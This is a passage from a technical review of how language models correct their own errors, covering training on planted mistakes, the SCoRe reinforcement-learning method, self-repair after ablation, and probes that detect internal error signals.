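| 50% | 93.6 | 94.5 |

More mistakes in the training text generally led to better results, and the models didn't learn to make the mistakes themselves. When the training text had a 20 percent chance of a mistake before each step, the models went back less than 0.3 times per solution on average, because a correct step was still the most likely next step. Since they went back so rarely, some of the gain may have come from better first attempts rather than from corrections. Seeing premature steps marked as wrong may have taught the models what to avoid.

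The models trained on flawless solutions had never seen the special token, so they had no obvious way to take back a step. Ye and colleagues therefore added a small detector that read the model's internal error signals. Whenever it found a mistake, the program deleted the sentence and let the model try again, up to ten times. Accuracy on the hardest problems in the first column rose only from about 78 to 80 percent. With a perfect detector it reached 84 percent, or 86 with up to 50 retries. That is slightly better than the model trained with a 5 percent chance of mistakes, but well below those trained with 10 percent or more. This partly answers the worry that the comparison was unfair. The internal signals of a model trained on flawless text often indicate a mistake, but letting it retry the step helps less than training it on many corrections would have.

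These were artificial problems with one main type of error, and a natural corpus is much more varied. Ye and colleagues present the work as a guide to preparing such data, not as a measurement of commercial models. They also tried a kind of mistake that is easier to produce, in which a randomly chosen later step appeared too early and was then withdrawn. It worked almost as well, although some of those steps weren't really wrong.

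### Adding correction after pretraining

The same skill was harder to add after pretraining. When Ye and colleagues took a model pretrained on flawless solutions and fine-tuned it on corrections with LoRA, a method that makes only limited changes to the weights, accuracy barely changed. Fine-tuning all the weights worked with enough data, but training on that much data resembled more pretraining. *Reflection Pretraining Enables Token-Level Self-Correction in Biological Sequence Models* (2025) reports a similar contrast for models that write out protein fragments. Pretraining on errors and corrections improved precision in all nine species tested, but fine-tuning on them hardly helped, and the fine-tuned model never used the token provided for reconsidering.

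Wu and colleagues saw the same difficulty with artificial errors in multiplication and Sudoku. Their models learned to correct artificial errors far better than natural ones, so overall accuracy improved only a little. It rose by less than 5 points in multiplication, and in Sudoku by about 10 points for two models and not at all for the third. They had chosen Sudoku because a move is much easier to check than to find, which should make correction easier. In a quarter of the cases where Qwen2.5 failed to correct a natural error in multiplication, it repeated the same wrong step. Wu and colleagues suggest that a model may learn to compute a step and to check it through separate mechanisms, without learning to use the check to change the computation.

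Artificial errors can't be the whole explanation, since Ye's were artificial too. The two studies differ in training stage, task and model, so Ye's own comparison of pretraining with fine-tuning is better evidence that timing matters, or at least that small changes to the weights aren't enough.

More realistic examples help somewhat. Chen, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Reflective Recovery*, cut a reasoning model's failed solutions off halfway, had the model continue from there, and trained it on the continuations that reached the right answer. For comparison, they trained the same model on an equal number of solutions that were right from the start. Training on these recoveries raised the 7-billion-parameter model's score on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, from 30.0 to 37.5 percent, while training on the ordinary correct solutions raised it to 34.7. Across seven benchmarks, training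 on recoveries was better by about 1.4 points on average. Some of that advantage may come from practising on harder problems, and the first half of a failed solution doesn't always contain the error.

Training on more examples of successful correction doesn't reliably teach models to correct themselves. *The Two-Stage Decision-Sampling Hypothesis* (2026) collects figures from an experiment in *First Try Matters* that varied the share of such examples. When every reflection in the training data fixed a wrong answer, the trained Qwen2.5-7B turned wrong answers into right ones at a rate of 3.6 percent. The rate was 4.5 percent when half of the reflections did so and 4.1 percent when none did. The proposed explanation is that fine-tuning makes all the words of a good solution more likely together, without separately reinforcing the decision to reconsider, so a model can learn to sound reflective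 without learning when to reconsider an answer.

### Rewarding a successful revision

Reinforcement learning trains a model on its own mistakes and can reward it for correcting them. *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues, 2024) introduces a method called SCoRe, developed at Google DeepMind. The model answers a problem, receives an instruction to correct the answer if necessary, and answers again. Training uses an answer key to assign rewards, but testing does not use the key.

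Rewarding right second answers turned out not to be enough. The model learned to give its best answer first and then leave it alone, which earns just as much on the training problems as making a mistake and fixing it. SCoRe counters this in two stages. The first trains the second answer while holding the first close to what the model would have written anyway, so that there are still mistakes to fix. The second stage trains both answers and adds a bonus to the reward for the second:

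bonus = α · (r₂ − r₁)

Here r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and α is a positive constant, ideally above 1. The bonus is α for correcting a wrong answer, −α for changing a right answer to a wrong one, and 0 otherwise.

The following table gives accuracy, fix rates and break rates in percent, calculated from the published shares of all problems. HumanEval is a set of programming tasks.

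| Model and task | First answer | Second answer | Fix rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Flash, MATH, before training | 52.6 | 41.4 | 9.7 | 30.0 |
| The same, fine-tuned on wrong and right answers in pairs | 52.4 | 54.2 | 11.3 | 6.9 |
| The same, after SCoRe | 60.0 | 64.4 | 14.5 | 2.3 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro, HumanEval, before training | 53.7 | 56.7 | 17.1 | 9.1 |
| The same, after SCoRe | 52.4 | 64.6 | 31.9 | 5.7 |

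Before SCoRe training, revision lowered the model's accuracy on MATH by 11.2 points. Afterwards, revision raised it by 4.4 points. Of this 15.6-point improvement, 14.4 points came from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones, and 1.2 came from fixing more wrong answers. On the programming tasks, most of the improvement came from fixing wrong answers, so SCoRe also made the model better at correcting mistakes.

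The starting point on MATH was also unusually bad. The review prompt included the warning that there "might be an error in the solution above", and similar wording had hurt earlier models. With the prompts from Self-Refine, the same untrained model lost only 1 point. Measured from that baseline, the improvement is 5.4 points. Ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers raised first-answer accuracy to 61.8 percent, 2.6 points below SCoRe's second answer. When that single-answer model revised its answers, its accuracy fell by 2.4 points, which shows that learning to solve problems doesn't automatically teach a model to revise its solutions.

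SCoRe passed a test that many review methods fail. Kumar and colleagues compared its revisions with extra independent attempts, allowing 32 solutions per problem in both cases. Taking the most common of 32 independent answers raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while using half of the 32 solutions for revisions raised it by 10.5. The trained model therefore gained more from revising its first answers than from starting again.

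The training used no corrections written by people or by a stronger model, so SCoRe must have built on corrections that Gemini could already sometimes produce. The result shows that reinforcement learning can strengthen the ability, but because Gemini was a finished assistant before the experiment began, it doesn't show whether the model had first learned the ability from text.

### Which sense of "innate" survives

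The evidence partly supports the weakest sense of "innate", that a base model has some ability to correct itself before any training as an assistant. As pretraining continued, OLMo-2 checkpoints more often objected explicitly to errors and went on to reach the right answer. This worked best when the error was not the model's own and the word "Wait" was added to prompt an objection. Nobody has yet shown that, after making their own errors, the checkpoints did better by continuing than they would have by starting again.

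The evidence gives less support to the claim that models can learn to correct themselves without examples of correction. Ye's models trained on flawless solutions could often detect a mistake but were poor at repairing it, even when they had a way to go back. The strongest claim, that the architecture produces the ability regardless of the training text, has the least support, because models with the same architecture differed widely in accuracy when the main difference between them was whether their training text contained corrections.

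Artificial word problems may be too narrow to rule out either claim, since a model with broad knowledge of the world might be able to correct errors without having seen a correction. Testing this would require repeating Ye's comparison with a large natural corpus. Filtering out the corrections would be laborious because people correct themselves in many ways that don't involve the word "wait".

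## How networks compensate for damage and noisy input

A Transformer can correct itself in writing, and it can also compensate for a fault while computing a single token. Researchers discovered this by deliberately damaging trained networks. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024) deleted layers and swapped neighbouring ones, and the models kept 72 to 95 percent of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Damage to the middle layers did the least harm.

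This doesn't yet show that the network compensated, because the missing layer may not have been doing much. Researchers first have to know what the layer was contributing.

### Measuring what a missing part contributed

The residual stream makes this possible because every layer adds its output to the stream. After the last layer, the network converts the total into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. Researchers can therefore work out how much any one part adds to a token's logit, which they call the part's direct effect.

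They can also ablate the part, which means removing its output and running the rest of the network without it. The crudest way is to replace the output with zeros. Resample ablation instead replaces it with the same part's output on an unrelated text.

Removing a part ought to cost at least its direct effect, and more if later layers relied on its output. It often costs less, and the difference is called self-repair:

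self-repair = change in logit − change in direct effect

*Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (Rushing and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of an attention head, one of several units that work in parallel in an attention layer. If the head adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit but removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, later parts of the model have made up the other 0.3.

### The Hydra effect

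In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter model from Google DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They gave it 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport Honus Wagner played, and ablated one layer at a time. When they ablated an important attention layer, a slightly later attention layer often contributed more to the answer than before. They called this the Hydra effect, after the monster that grows new heads when it loses one.

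The late MLP layers, which process each position separately, compensated in a different way. They normally lowered the logit of the leading token, but after an ablation they lowered it less. The two effects were strongest in the middle of the network, where together they restored about 70 percent of the lost logit.

Self-repair by a spare part and by an eraser can look alike in the network's output, but only the spare part responds to failure. It does nothing while the main part works and takes over when the main part fails. An eraser always subtracts some of what the main part adds, so removing the main part also removes the subtraction. Most of the later disagreement has been about how much self-repair comes from erasers.

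Earlier work on GPT-2 Small had found "backup" heads and suggested that they resulted from dropout, a training method that switches off random parts of a network and so forces it to work without them. But Chinchilla, which was trained without dropout, also repairs itself, so dropout can't be necessary for self-repair. McGrath and colleagues conjectured that ordinary training sometimes breaks parts of the network by accident, which would have a similar effect. They also suggested that self-repair may be an instance of "universality", the tendency of different networks to learn similar mechanisms. At that point the evidence came from very few models and tasks.

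### Partial and uneven repair

Rushing and Nanda extended the evidence by ablating individual heads instead of whole layers, using general text instead of factual prompts, and testing models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. Ablating many of the heads in later layers triggered self-repair, but the repair was partial on average and varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes the rest of the model overcompensated and did better without the head.

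Part of the repair turned out to be a side effect of arithmetic. Before the final step, the network divides the residual stream by a number S that is proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head usually shortens the vector, so the network divides by a smaller number, S′, and everything that remains counts for more. If nothing else in the network responds, then

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) · logit + (S/S′) · change in direct effect

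Suppose the right token has a logit of 15 and the head had contributed 0.5. If S is 2 percent larger than S′, the first term is +0.30 and the second is −0.51. The logit falls by only 0.21, so rescaling alone has produced 0.29 of self-repair. But rescaling multiplies all the logits by the same factor, so by itself it doesn't change the ranking of the tokens. Rushing and Nanda give a rough estimate that in many layers rescaling offsets about 30 percent of a head's direct effect on average.

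They traced another part to individual neurons that partly erase a head's output. If a head adds x to a logit and a later neuron subtracts 0.7x in response, removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.3x, because the neuron stops subtracting. A few neurons accounted for much of this effect. In Llama-7B, whose layers have 11,008 neurons each, a single neuron offset at least a tenth of one head's direct effect in over 40 percent of cases, though which neuron did so varied by prompt.

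Rushing and Nanda at first assumed that self-repair served a purpose in models. The rescaling result made them more cautious, because ablation puts a network into states that real text may never produce, and some apparent repair may be an accident of that. They also discuss what they call the iterative inference hypothesis, in which each layer starts from the current guess about the next token and reduces its error. If an early head fails to do a job, the signal that the job needs doing stays in the residual stream, and a later head can respond to it. As the hypothesis predicts, some heads add less when their own output is already present. But heads that do very basic jobs, such as looking up the previous token, don't seem to have replacements.

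### Opposition that was there all along

In October 2026, Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu argued in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that self-repair has a single explanation and isn't really repair. In their account, the parts that seem to compensate for a removed part were already opposing it in the intact network, and ablation merely ends that opposition.

A single ablation can't test this, since both a spare and an eraser would contribute more after it. Ahmad and colleagues therefore changed the signal by degrees. They gave four instruction-tuned models pairs of statements that differed in one fact and asked whether each was true or false. In each model, one or two neurons carried 53 to 57 percent of the total effect on the verdict. The researchers set these core neurons to values along a scale λ, the "dose". At λ = 1 a core neuron has its normal value, at λ = −1 it has the value it takes for the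 opposite statement, and at 0 it is halfway between. They then measured how much each later unit supported the right verdict. They found that, between −1 and 1, this contribution E was close to a straight line:

E(λ) = own + γλ

Here "own" is what the unit contributes without the core's signal, and γ is how strongly it responds to that signal. Suppose own is 0.5 and γ is −2. In the intact model the unit contributes −1.5, so it works against the right verdict. If the core's signal is removed, the unit contributes +0.5, and if the signal is reversed, it contributes +2.5. In an ablation study, this would look like the unit compensating for the damage, although it followed the same rule throughout.

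A backup component that becomes active only after a failure should instead give a flat line followed by a rise. Of the 81 units tested, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses, with a typical error of 9 percent of each unit's range. The base versions of the models behaved the same way, so instruction tuning didn't create the effect.

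This is good evidence that these models don't rely on spare units that switch on after damage, but it covers one task and one token of output. The researchers also chose the units for promoting or suppressing words for truth and falsity. In a second test, on the GPT-2 Small task where others first found backup heads, seven of ten heads followed the law, so other mechanisms may also be involved. Rescaling explained at most 4.5 percent of the compensation they examined, far less than in Rushing and Nanda's experiments. Setting a neuron to its opposite value may shorten the residual stream less than removing a head does, which could explain the difference.

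Two other papers suggest that ending an opposition explains only part of how networks compensate. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) describes a backup head in GPT-2 Small whose direct contribution rose from +0.07 to +0.21 when the main heads were removed. The head was already slightly helpful, so "opposition" doesn't describe it well. It could still satisfy Ahmad's law, which requires only a negative slope, but two measurements can't show whether the rise was gradual.

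*When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) reports both kinds of compensation in one model. As the researchers removed ten retrieval heads from Pythia-410M one by one, the heads that normally suppress copied tokens almost stopped suppressing them, while backup heads contributed more. Cutting only the direct connection from the retrieval heads to the backup heads did not make the backup heads contribute more, so whatever triggers them must involve other routes through the network.

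### Layers that oppose the layer before

Ablation shows how a network responds to damage, which never happens in normal use. *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* (Patrawala, Feng and colleagues, 2025), presented at NeurIPS, reports something similar in undamaged networks. It compares the vectors that different layers add to the residual stream, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors pointing the same way, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. Over about 100,000 tokens, the average for neighbouring layers was around −0.2. Vectors from layers further apart were mostly unrelated or slightly aligned.

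A value of −0.2 is large in 4,096 dimensions, where random vectors almost never reach even −0.1. The team also showed that the later layer responds to the earlier one. When they doubled what a layer added, the next layer opposed it more strongly, and when they reduced it, the opposition weakened. In some directions the next layer removed nearly everything the previous one had added, while in others it added more.

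The pattern appeared in Llama 3, OLMo, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen2 but not in GPT-2 or Microsoft's Phi models. A revised version of the paper (2026) suggests dropout as the reason. Phi-3 is based on the design of Llama 2 but, like GPT-2, applies dropout after its attention and MLP blocks. This explanation makes some sense, because when one layer cancels another, dropping part of either leaves an unwanted remainder. But two families are little evidence, and Phi models also differ from the others in their training text. Training two copies of one model, with and without dropout, would test the explanation, but nobody has reported doing so.

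Researchers first found backup heads in the same model, GPT-2, so a network can have self-repair without this cancellation between neighbours. The two are probably different mechanisms, even though both are called correction.

Cancellation between layers is learned. In OLMo 7B, it was absent after 5 percent of pretraining and had begun to appear by 21 percent, so the architecture alone doesn't produce it. The two exceptions show that it isn't universal even among Transformers. It seems to arise from ordinary next-token prediction, without anyone aiming for it.

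Patrawala and colleagues interpret this cancellation as "propose and reject". For the final digits of 1,808,202, one layer might propose hundreds, thousands and millions as possible meanings, and the next might use the context to remove those that don't fit. Cancellation was more frequent on numbers, dates and punctuation, whose meaning depends heavily on context, than on words like "sustainability". However, they did not test this interpretation directly, and their measurements show only that a layer removes some of what the previous layer wrote, not that what it removed was wrong.

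### Disturbances that fade

Networks also resist small disturbances to the residual stream. If researchers nudge the vector at an early layer, the vector near the end of the network hardly changes until the nudge passes a certain size. In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs* (June 2026), Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim asked whether the direction of the nudge also matters.

The question comes from a theory about how networks store information. A model seems to represent more features, such as gender or the language of a text, than its vectors have dimensions. The directions for different features must overlap, so each active feature slightly activates the others. To compute reliably, the network has to suppress this interference without suppressing the features themselves. It should therefore be more sensitive to a small change in a vector along a single feature's direction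 than to one along a mixture of features' directions.

To find candidate directions, they took the average difference between pairs of sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home". They turned the vector towards one such direction, towards another, or towards a mixture of the two, and recorded how far they had to turn it before the output responded. Let x and y be the amounts of the two directions in a mixture, scaled so that either direction alone triggers a response at 1. Mixtures then trigger a response when

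xᵖ + yᵖ = 1

If p is 2, only the overall size of the nudge matters. If p is greater than 2, a nudge that mixes directions has to be larger than one in a single direction to have the same effect. The average p for Gemma-2-9B was 2.42 for directions from sentence pairs, 2.2 to 2.3 for two other kinds of candidate feature, and 2.03 to 2.05 for three kinds of control, including random directions. The result for sentence pairs held in five more models, from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral, Aya and Yi families.

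The difference is consistent but small. With p = 2.3, a typical value for the sentence pairs, an equal mixture has to be only about 5 percent larger than a nudge in a single direction to have the same effect. The true figure may be higher, since the candidate directions are probably only approximations of the model's features. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also point out that resistance to small nudges may be a general robustness that the network learned for some other reason, rather than error correction.

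In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) found that the vectors produced by real text in Llama, OLMo and Qwen models lie in "basins", regions towards which the layers draw nearby vectors. Artificial vectors gradually came to behave more like those from real text as they passed through the layers. The researchers compare this to a dead trout, which can swim upstream in turbulent water purely because of the shape of its body. The network may also be able to correct errors without any active control.

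Basins keep a model coherent but don't ensure that its output is right, because they hold a wrong state in place just as well as a right one. Llama 3 8B Instruct, for example, has one basin for refusing a request and another for complying. When the researchers pushed the vector into the refusal basin at a single token, the model refused a harmless request.

### Corrupted number sequences

The damage can also be in the input. In *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (September 2026), Garg and Beck trained two very small Transformers from scratch to continue sequences of numbers. The models had attention layers but no MLPs, and the larger one had 10 layers and 4 million parameters. Some sequences rose or fell by a fixed step, some alternately rose and fell (such as 2, 5, 3, 6, 4, 7), and some had a step that grew by one each time. All the training sequences were correct.

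In the tests, Garg and Beck replaced some of the numbers with zeros or with other wrong numbers and asked for the next number in the original sequence. They never altered the last number shown. These are the larger model's results with zeros:

| Share of numbers replaced | Accuracy | Chance that the second-to-last number is intact |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 94.9% | about 90% |
| 30% | 67.0% | about 70% |
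| 50% | 22.6% | about 50% |

The last column, which isn't from the paper, shows roughly how a program that used only the last two numbers would score on sequences with a fixed step. Those two numbers are enough to work out the next one, even if the rest are damaged. The comparison with the model is rough because the model's figures seem to cover all the kinds of sequence, some of which need more than two numbers. Still, many of the model's successes may be cases in which the damage missed the numbers it needed, so nothing had to be restored.

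Garg and Beck traced this process inside the network by running the model on a corrupted sequence and replacing its internal vectors, one position at a time, with those from the correct sequence. They describe two phases. In the first layer, replacing the vector at a corrupted position had about 20 times as much effect as replacing one at a clean position. By the third or fourth layer, replacing vectors at clean positions had the larger effect, and towards the end almost all the effect was at the final position, where the model makes its prediction. They found the same general pattern when five instruction-tuned models with 1 to 32 billion parameters answered questions containing misspelled or replaced words.

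Much of this follows from how any Transformer works. At the first layer, the damage has barely spread, so the vectors at clean positions are nearly the same in both runs and replacing them changes little. By the last layer, only the final position can affect the prediction. The phases reflect how information travels through the network, but they don't show that any part of it identified the wrong numbers and replaced them.

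When the small model answered correctly, its final vector stayed close to the one for the undamaged sequence, with a cosine similarity of about 0.95, compared with about 0.40 when it failed. No single layer was essential. Garg and Beck made all eight heads in a layer spread their attention evenly over the preceding text. With 30 percent of the numbers replaced, this lowered average accuracy only from 67 to 65 percent.

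The researchers call the ability spontaneous because the models weren't trained on corrupted sequences. That's fair, but they trained the models with dropout, which randomly switched off a tenth of the internal values it was applied to. The models therefore had some practice with missing values, though not with incorrect ones.

Training on corrupted sequences helped much more. The original model's accuracy fell to 50 percent when about 40 percent of the numbers were wrong. After further training on sequences with half their numbers replaced by zeros, it could tolerate errors in 90 percent of the numbers, and it was still 99.7 percent accurate on clean sequences. With 90 percent wrong, a sequence of 100 numbers still has ten intact ones, and any two of them are enough to work out a fixed step. However, a model trained with 90 percent of the numbers replaced got only 60 percent of clean sequences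 right.

### Why this isn't noticing a mistake

Compensation is more plausibly untaught than written self-correction. A model can learn to write corrections by imitating its training text, but it can't learn that way to keep working without one of its attention layers. Self-repair must come from how training shapes the network or, in the case of rescaling, largely from the network's design. Researchers have also found it in nearly every model family where they have looked for it.

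But compensation after an ablation succeeds when it brings the output closer to what the intact network would have produced, whether or not that output was right. Suppose an intact model wrongly names Sydney as the capital of Australia. If someone removes a head that promotes "Sydney" and later layers compensate perfectly, the model will still output "Sydney". Similarly, the opposing units in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* work against the core neurons whether those neurons are right or wrong.

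Recovering from noisy input is closer to finding a mistake, since a zero in the middle of a steadily rising sequence conflicts with everything around it. A model's own mistake often creates no such conflict. Once a wrong token is in the text, later steps tend to build on it, as when Serval's model kept counting from a number that was ten too high. Compensation happens while the network computes a token and can't change that token once it is written. The model has to correct it in later text, as Llama-3.3-70B occasionally did in McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues' *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*, when it interrupted itself after the researchers had steered it off topic.

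*Wrong Before Right* (Deng, 2026) reports the closest thing to silent correction of a real mistake. In 17 models from three families, the middle layers briefly favoured the wrong answer to a question before the late layers switched to the right one. If this happens often, some errors disappear before they reach the output. However, a preference in the middle layers isn't yet an answer, and the late layers may be finishing the calculation rather than correcting a mistake.

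A more direct test would start with questions that the intact model gets wrong, damage the parts that promote the wrong answer, and see which way the rest of the network moves the result. The main experiments on self-repair weren't designed for this. McGrath and colleagues used facts that their model could complete correctly, and Ahmad and colleagues kept only statement pairs that each model had judged correctly.

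## Whether models register their own errors internally

A network that makes up for a missing layer restores a wrong output as readily as a right one. To detect a mistake, it needs internal activity that differs between right and wrong answers. Researchers look for such activity with probes. A probe is a simple classifier that reads one property from a model's internal vectors. To build one for errors, researchers collect many of a model's answers, label each as right or wrong, and record the vector h at a chosen layer and position. They then find weights w and a constant b for the formula

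P(the answer is wrong) = σ(w · h + b)

where σ converts any number into one between 0 and 1. The model itself stays the same. If the probe also works on answers that played no part in building it, the vectors contain information that goes with being wrong.

### Errors in addition

Sun, Stolfo and Sachan (2025), in *Probing for Arithmetic Errors in Language Models*, gave Gemma 2 2B sums such as 327 + 471 and recorded the residual stream at the equals sign, just before the model wrote its answer. They chose 800 sums, half of which the model got wrong, and focused on the hundreds digit, where most of the errors occurred. In the last layers, their probes predicted the digit the model would write with about 92 percent accuracy. Other probes recovered the correct digit about as accurately, even though half of the model's answers were wrong. Most of the probes that predicted whether the model would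 be right were over 90 percent accurate, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

A probe might find the correct sum by doing the addition itself. Sun and colleagues think this is unlikely, because probes could read both original numbers almost perfectly at layer 5 but could read the correct sum only in much later layers. A probe that could add should have succeeded at layer 5 too. They think the late layers contain a partial, noisy version of the right answer, which the model sometimes fails to turn into output.

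Probes trained on bare sums were still about 85 percent accurate on addition steps in word problems. The team then used one of these probes to decide which steps the model should redo. The probe flagged 178 wrong steps and 22 correct ones. After each flagged step, the program added a message such as "That step looks suspicious" and had the model recalculate. With the best wordings, the model left all 22 correct steps unchanged but fixed only 21 of the 178 wrong ones.

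### Readable but unused

A successful probe shows that a model's activations contain information that predicts errors, but not that the model uses it. The probe may be detecting something that correlates with errors, such as the difficulty of the question. Even information about the error itself may have no effect on the rest of the network.

*The Validation Gap* (2025) describes how small models can miss errors when checking simple sums. The models could always work out the right result, but they checked the written one in their middle layers, before the right result was fully available. The check mostly compared digits, so it could miss an error when the same wrong number appeared in both the equation and the final answer. Linking the calculation to the check inside the network helped the models detect considerably more of these errors.

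Yuan, Su and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, looked for a signal of this kind in longer solutions and then tried to use it. They scored their probes by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen wrong solution gets a higher error score than a randomly chosen right one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect probe. On competition mathematics, the probe for Qwen2.5-3B reached 0.95. The model's stated confidence hardly differed between wrong and right solutions, averaging 4.55 out of 5 for wrong ones and 4.87 for right ones.

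The result for that model is unusually good, since four others scored between 0.72 and 0.85 on new problems. Much of the signal also seems to reflect how hard the problem is. When Yuan and colleagues compared right and wrong solutions to the same problem, the average error score was 0.28 for right solutions and 0.48 for wrong ones, with a lot of overlap. If the scores follow a bell curve, that gap corresponds to an AUROC of only about 0.65, though the comparison covers just 18 problems.

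Using the signal did little to improve accuracy. Pushing the internal vectors away from the "error" direction raised accuracy by at most 4 percentage points. Choosing the one with the lowest error score from 12 solutions gave two models 62 and 70 percent accuracy, while choosing the most common answer gave both 75 percent. The team also asked the models to retry only when the answer key showed they were wrong, which amounts to perfect error detection. Accuracy rose from 60 to 61 percent in one model and from 70 to 71 percent in the other, so the retries fixed about one wrong answer in 40 and one in 30, respectively.

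Yuan and colleagues conclude that the error signal is "diagnostic, not causal", mainly because copying vectors from a right solution into a wrong one produced incoherent text. But this may only mean that vectors from one text don't work in another. In the same test, subtracting the error direction raised one model's accuracy from 33 to 47 percent. The published percentages are consistent with as few as 15 trials, so the gain could be two extra right answers, but it doesn't support the claim that the signal has no effect.

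Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) reached a similar conclusion in a more controlled study, *On Reasoning Correctness Directions*. They trained a Transformer with 3 million parameters to combine six numbers into a target, marking each return to an earlier state. A program can determine exactly whether the target is still reachable. By the end of a solution, probes predicted whether the final answer would be right with an AUROC of about 0.94. The team used three methods to find a "correctness" direction, including a direct search for vectors that made right answers more likely, but none of the directions reliably improved the model's reasoning.

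A probe may add only a little to what the model's text already reveals. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen3 reasoning models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on hard mathematics. The probe had an AUROC of 0.81 for both models, compared with 0.78 and 0.77 for a classifier that used only eleven features of the text, such as how often the model wrote about checking its work.

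They also looked for the step that ruined each solution by rerunning the model several times from many points in the solution to find where it stopped reaching the right answer. None of their individual probes located this step better than a rule that picked a late step based on the solution's length. When a single step had ruined a solution from the 8B model, the probe still rated the final answer as probably right 81 percent of the time. An internal sign that an answer is wrong may therefore contain little usable information about where the mistake is.

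Planted errors are much easier for probes to detect. *The Knowing-Saying Gap* (2026) reports AUROCs above 0.98 in five models, but the probe's score didn't predict whether the error would reach the final answer.

Phan and colleagues found that reasoning models often recovered from planted errors without mentioning them. They averaged the models' internal vectors over right answers that followed faulty reasoning, and subtracted the average over right answers that followed sound reasoning. The words most closely associated with the difference included "Wait", "however" and "Nope". Adding this vector to the models' internal state made them better at identifying mistakes, and subtracting it made them worse. The vector could represent a general readiness to object rather than recognition of a particular mistake.

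### A confidence signal just after the answer

The best causal evidence for error detection comes from *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors*, published in April 2026 by Dharshan Kumaran and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind. They reason that a model that always picks the most likely token can't detect an error from the same probabilities that it used to choose its answer, because those probabilities already favour that answer, so it needs a second, partly independent evaluation.

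The researchers looked for an internal sign of error at the line break right after the answer, the first point where the network can use the complete answer. Because of the causal mask, the vector there can't depend on any later request to check the answer. Gemma 3 27B answered 7,227 trivia questions without reasoning and stated its confidence. It then received each answer again, judged it right or wrong with a single letter, and gave a second answer. Qwen 2.5 7B did the same with 3,500 questions.

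Accuracy rose from 75.5 percent on the first answers to 79.2 percent on the second for Gemma, and from 58.5 to 63.2 percent for Qwen. Some of this gain may come from chain of thought, since the second answers often contained reasoning, which wasn't allowed in the first. Both models detected only some of their errors. Gemma approved 98 percent of its right answers but also 68 percent of its wrong ones, while Qwen approved 95 percent of its right answers and 50 percent of its wrong ones.

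A probe of Gemma's activations at the line break predicted, with an AUROC of 0.96, which of its wrong answers the model would approve. Its stated confidence and token probabilities together gave an AUROC of 0.72. Gemma's verdict was therefore largely determined before it was asked to give one.

To test whether this vector affects the verdict, Kumaran and colleagues blanked out the answer inside the network, which removed Gemma's ability to distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. They then restored the original vector only at the line break, in one middle layer, and recovered about 74 percent of that ability. Restoring the vectors at two later positions had no effect, even though probes could read the verdict there too, so the model does not use this information at every position where it is present.

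The line break isn't the only source of the signal. Removing its vector alone had no effect on detection, but also removing the vector at the last token of the answer impaired it. The two positions seem to carry overlapping information. Qwen showed the same pattern.

They also tested whether the signal predicts which errors the model can fix. They used only the wrong answers that the model went on to change, and predicted whether the new answer would be right. The third row comes from MNLI, a task in which the model decides whether one statement follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither.

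| Model and task | Wrong answers changed | AUROC from stated confidence and output probabilities | AUROC from the probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, trivia | 856 | 0.475 | 0.614 |
| Qwen, trivia | 741 | 0.575 | 0.679 |
| Gemma, MNLI | 663 | 0.512 | 0.862 |

The probe did better each time, but on trivia its predictions were only modestly better than chance. The MNLI result looks much stronger, but the probe could do well there without any signal about the model's ability to fix the error. A model that changes its MNLI label has only two others to choose from, and the probe could simply be detecting which of the two fits the statements. A probe trained on one task was also close to chance on the other, so these results give no evidence of a general signal that an error is fixable.

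Gemma approved 59 percent of its own wrong answers, but only 31 percent of plausible wrong answers that the prompt attributed to another candidate in the same set of questions. This resembles the blind spot that Tsui measured with planted errors. However, Gemma could correctly answer most of the questions where a wrong answer was substituted, which made the substituted answers easier to reject.

Kumaran and colleagues say that models develop the second evaluation spontaneously. But both models they tested were instruction-tuned, so base models may lack it. They also suggest that reasoning models may have learned to use such a signal to decide when to backtrack, but they didn't test any.

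### Recovering from interference

In their steering study, McKenzie and colleagues caused the error themselves, so they knew its source. They used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that splits a model's internal vectors into many features, some of which correspond to recognisable topics. They asked a model to explain something, such as how to calculate a probability, and amplified an unrelated feature at every token.

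When researchers amplified a feature for body positions in Llama 3.3 70B, the model began explaining probability in terms of standing, sitting and lying down. It then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a mostly relevant explanation despite the continuing interference. The model restarted in 7.4 percent of 4,877 responses and improved on its first attempt in 3.8 percent. In four smaller models from the Llama and Gemma families, successful restarts stayed below 1 percent. The researchers can't tell whether size, design or training explains the difference, and they counted only explicit restarts. No model restarted in 7,892 trials without interference.

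The researchers then identified 26 features that differed between responses that matched their prompts and responses that didn't. Removing these features cut restarts from 7.4 to 5.5 percent of responses and successful recoveries from 3.8 to 2.8 percent. When 26 random features with similar activity were removed instead, the recovery rate was 4.2 percent, and the difference from 3.8 percent was within the margin of error. On 20 new prompts, removing the chosen features cut recoveries by 30 to 45 percent. The features therefore contribute to recovery, but they don't form a simple error detector, because about half were more active when the text was on topic, and removing either half reduced recovery.

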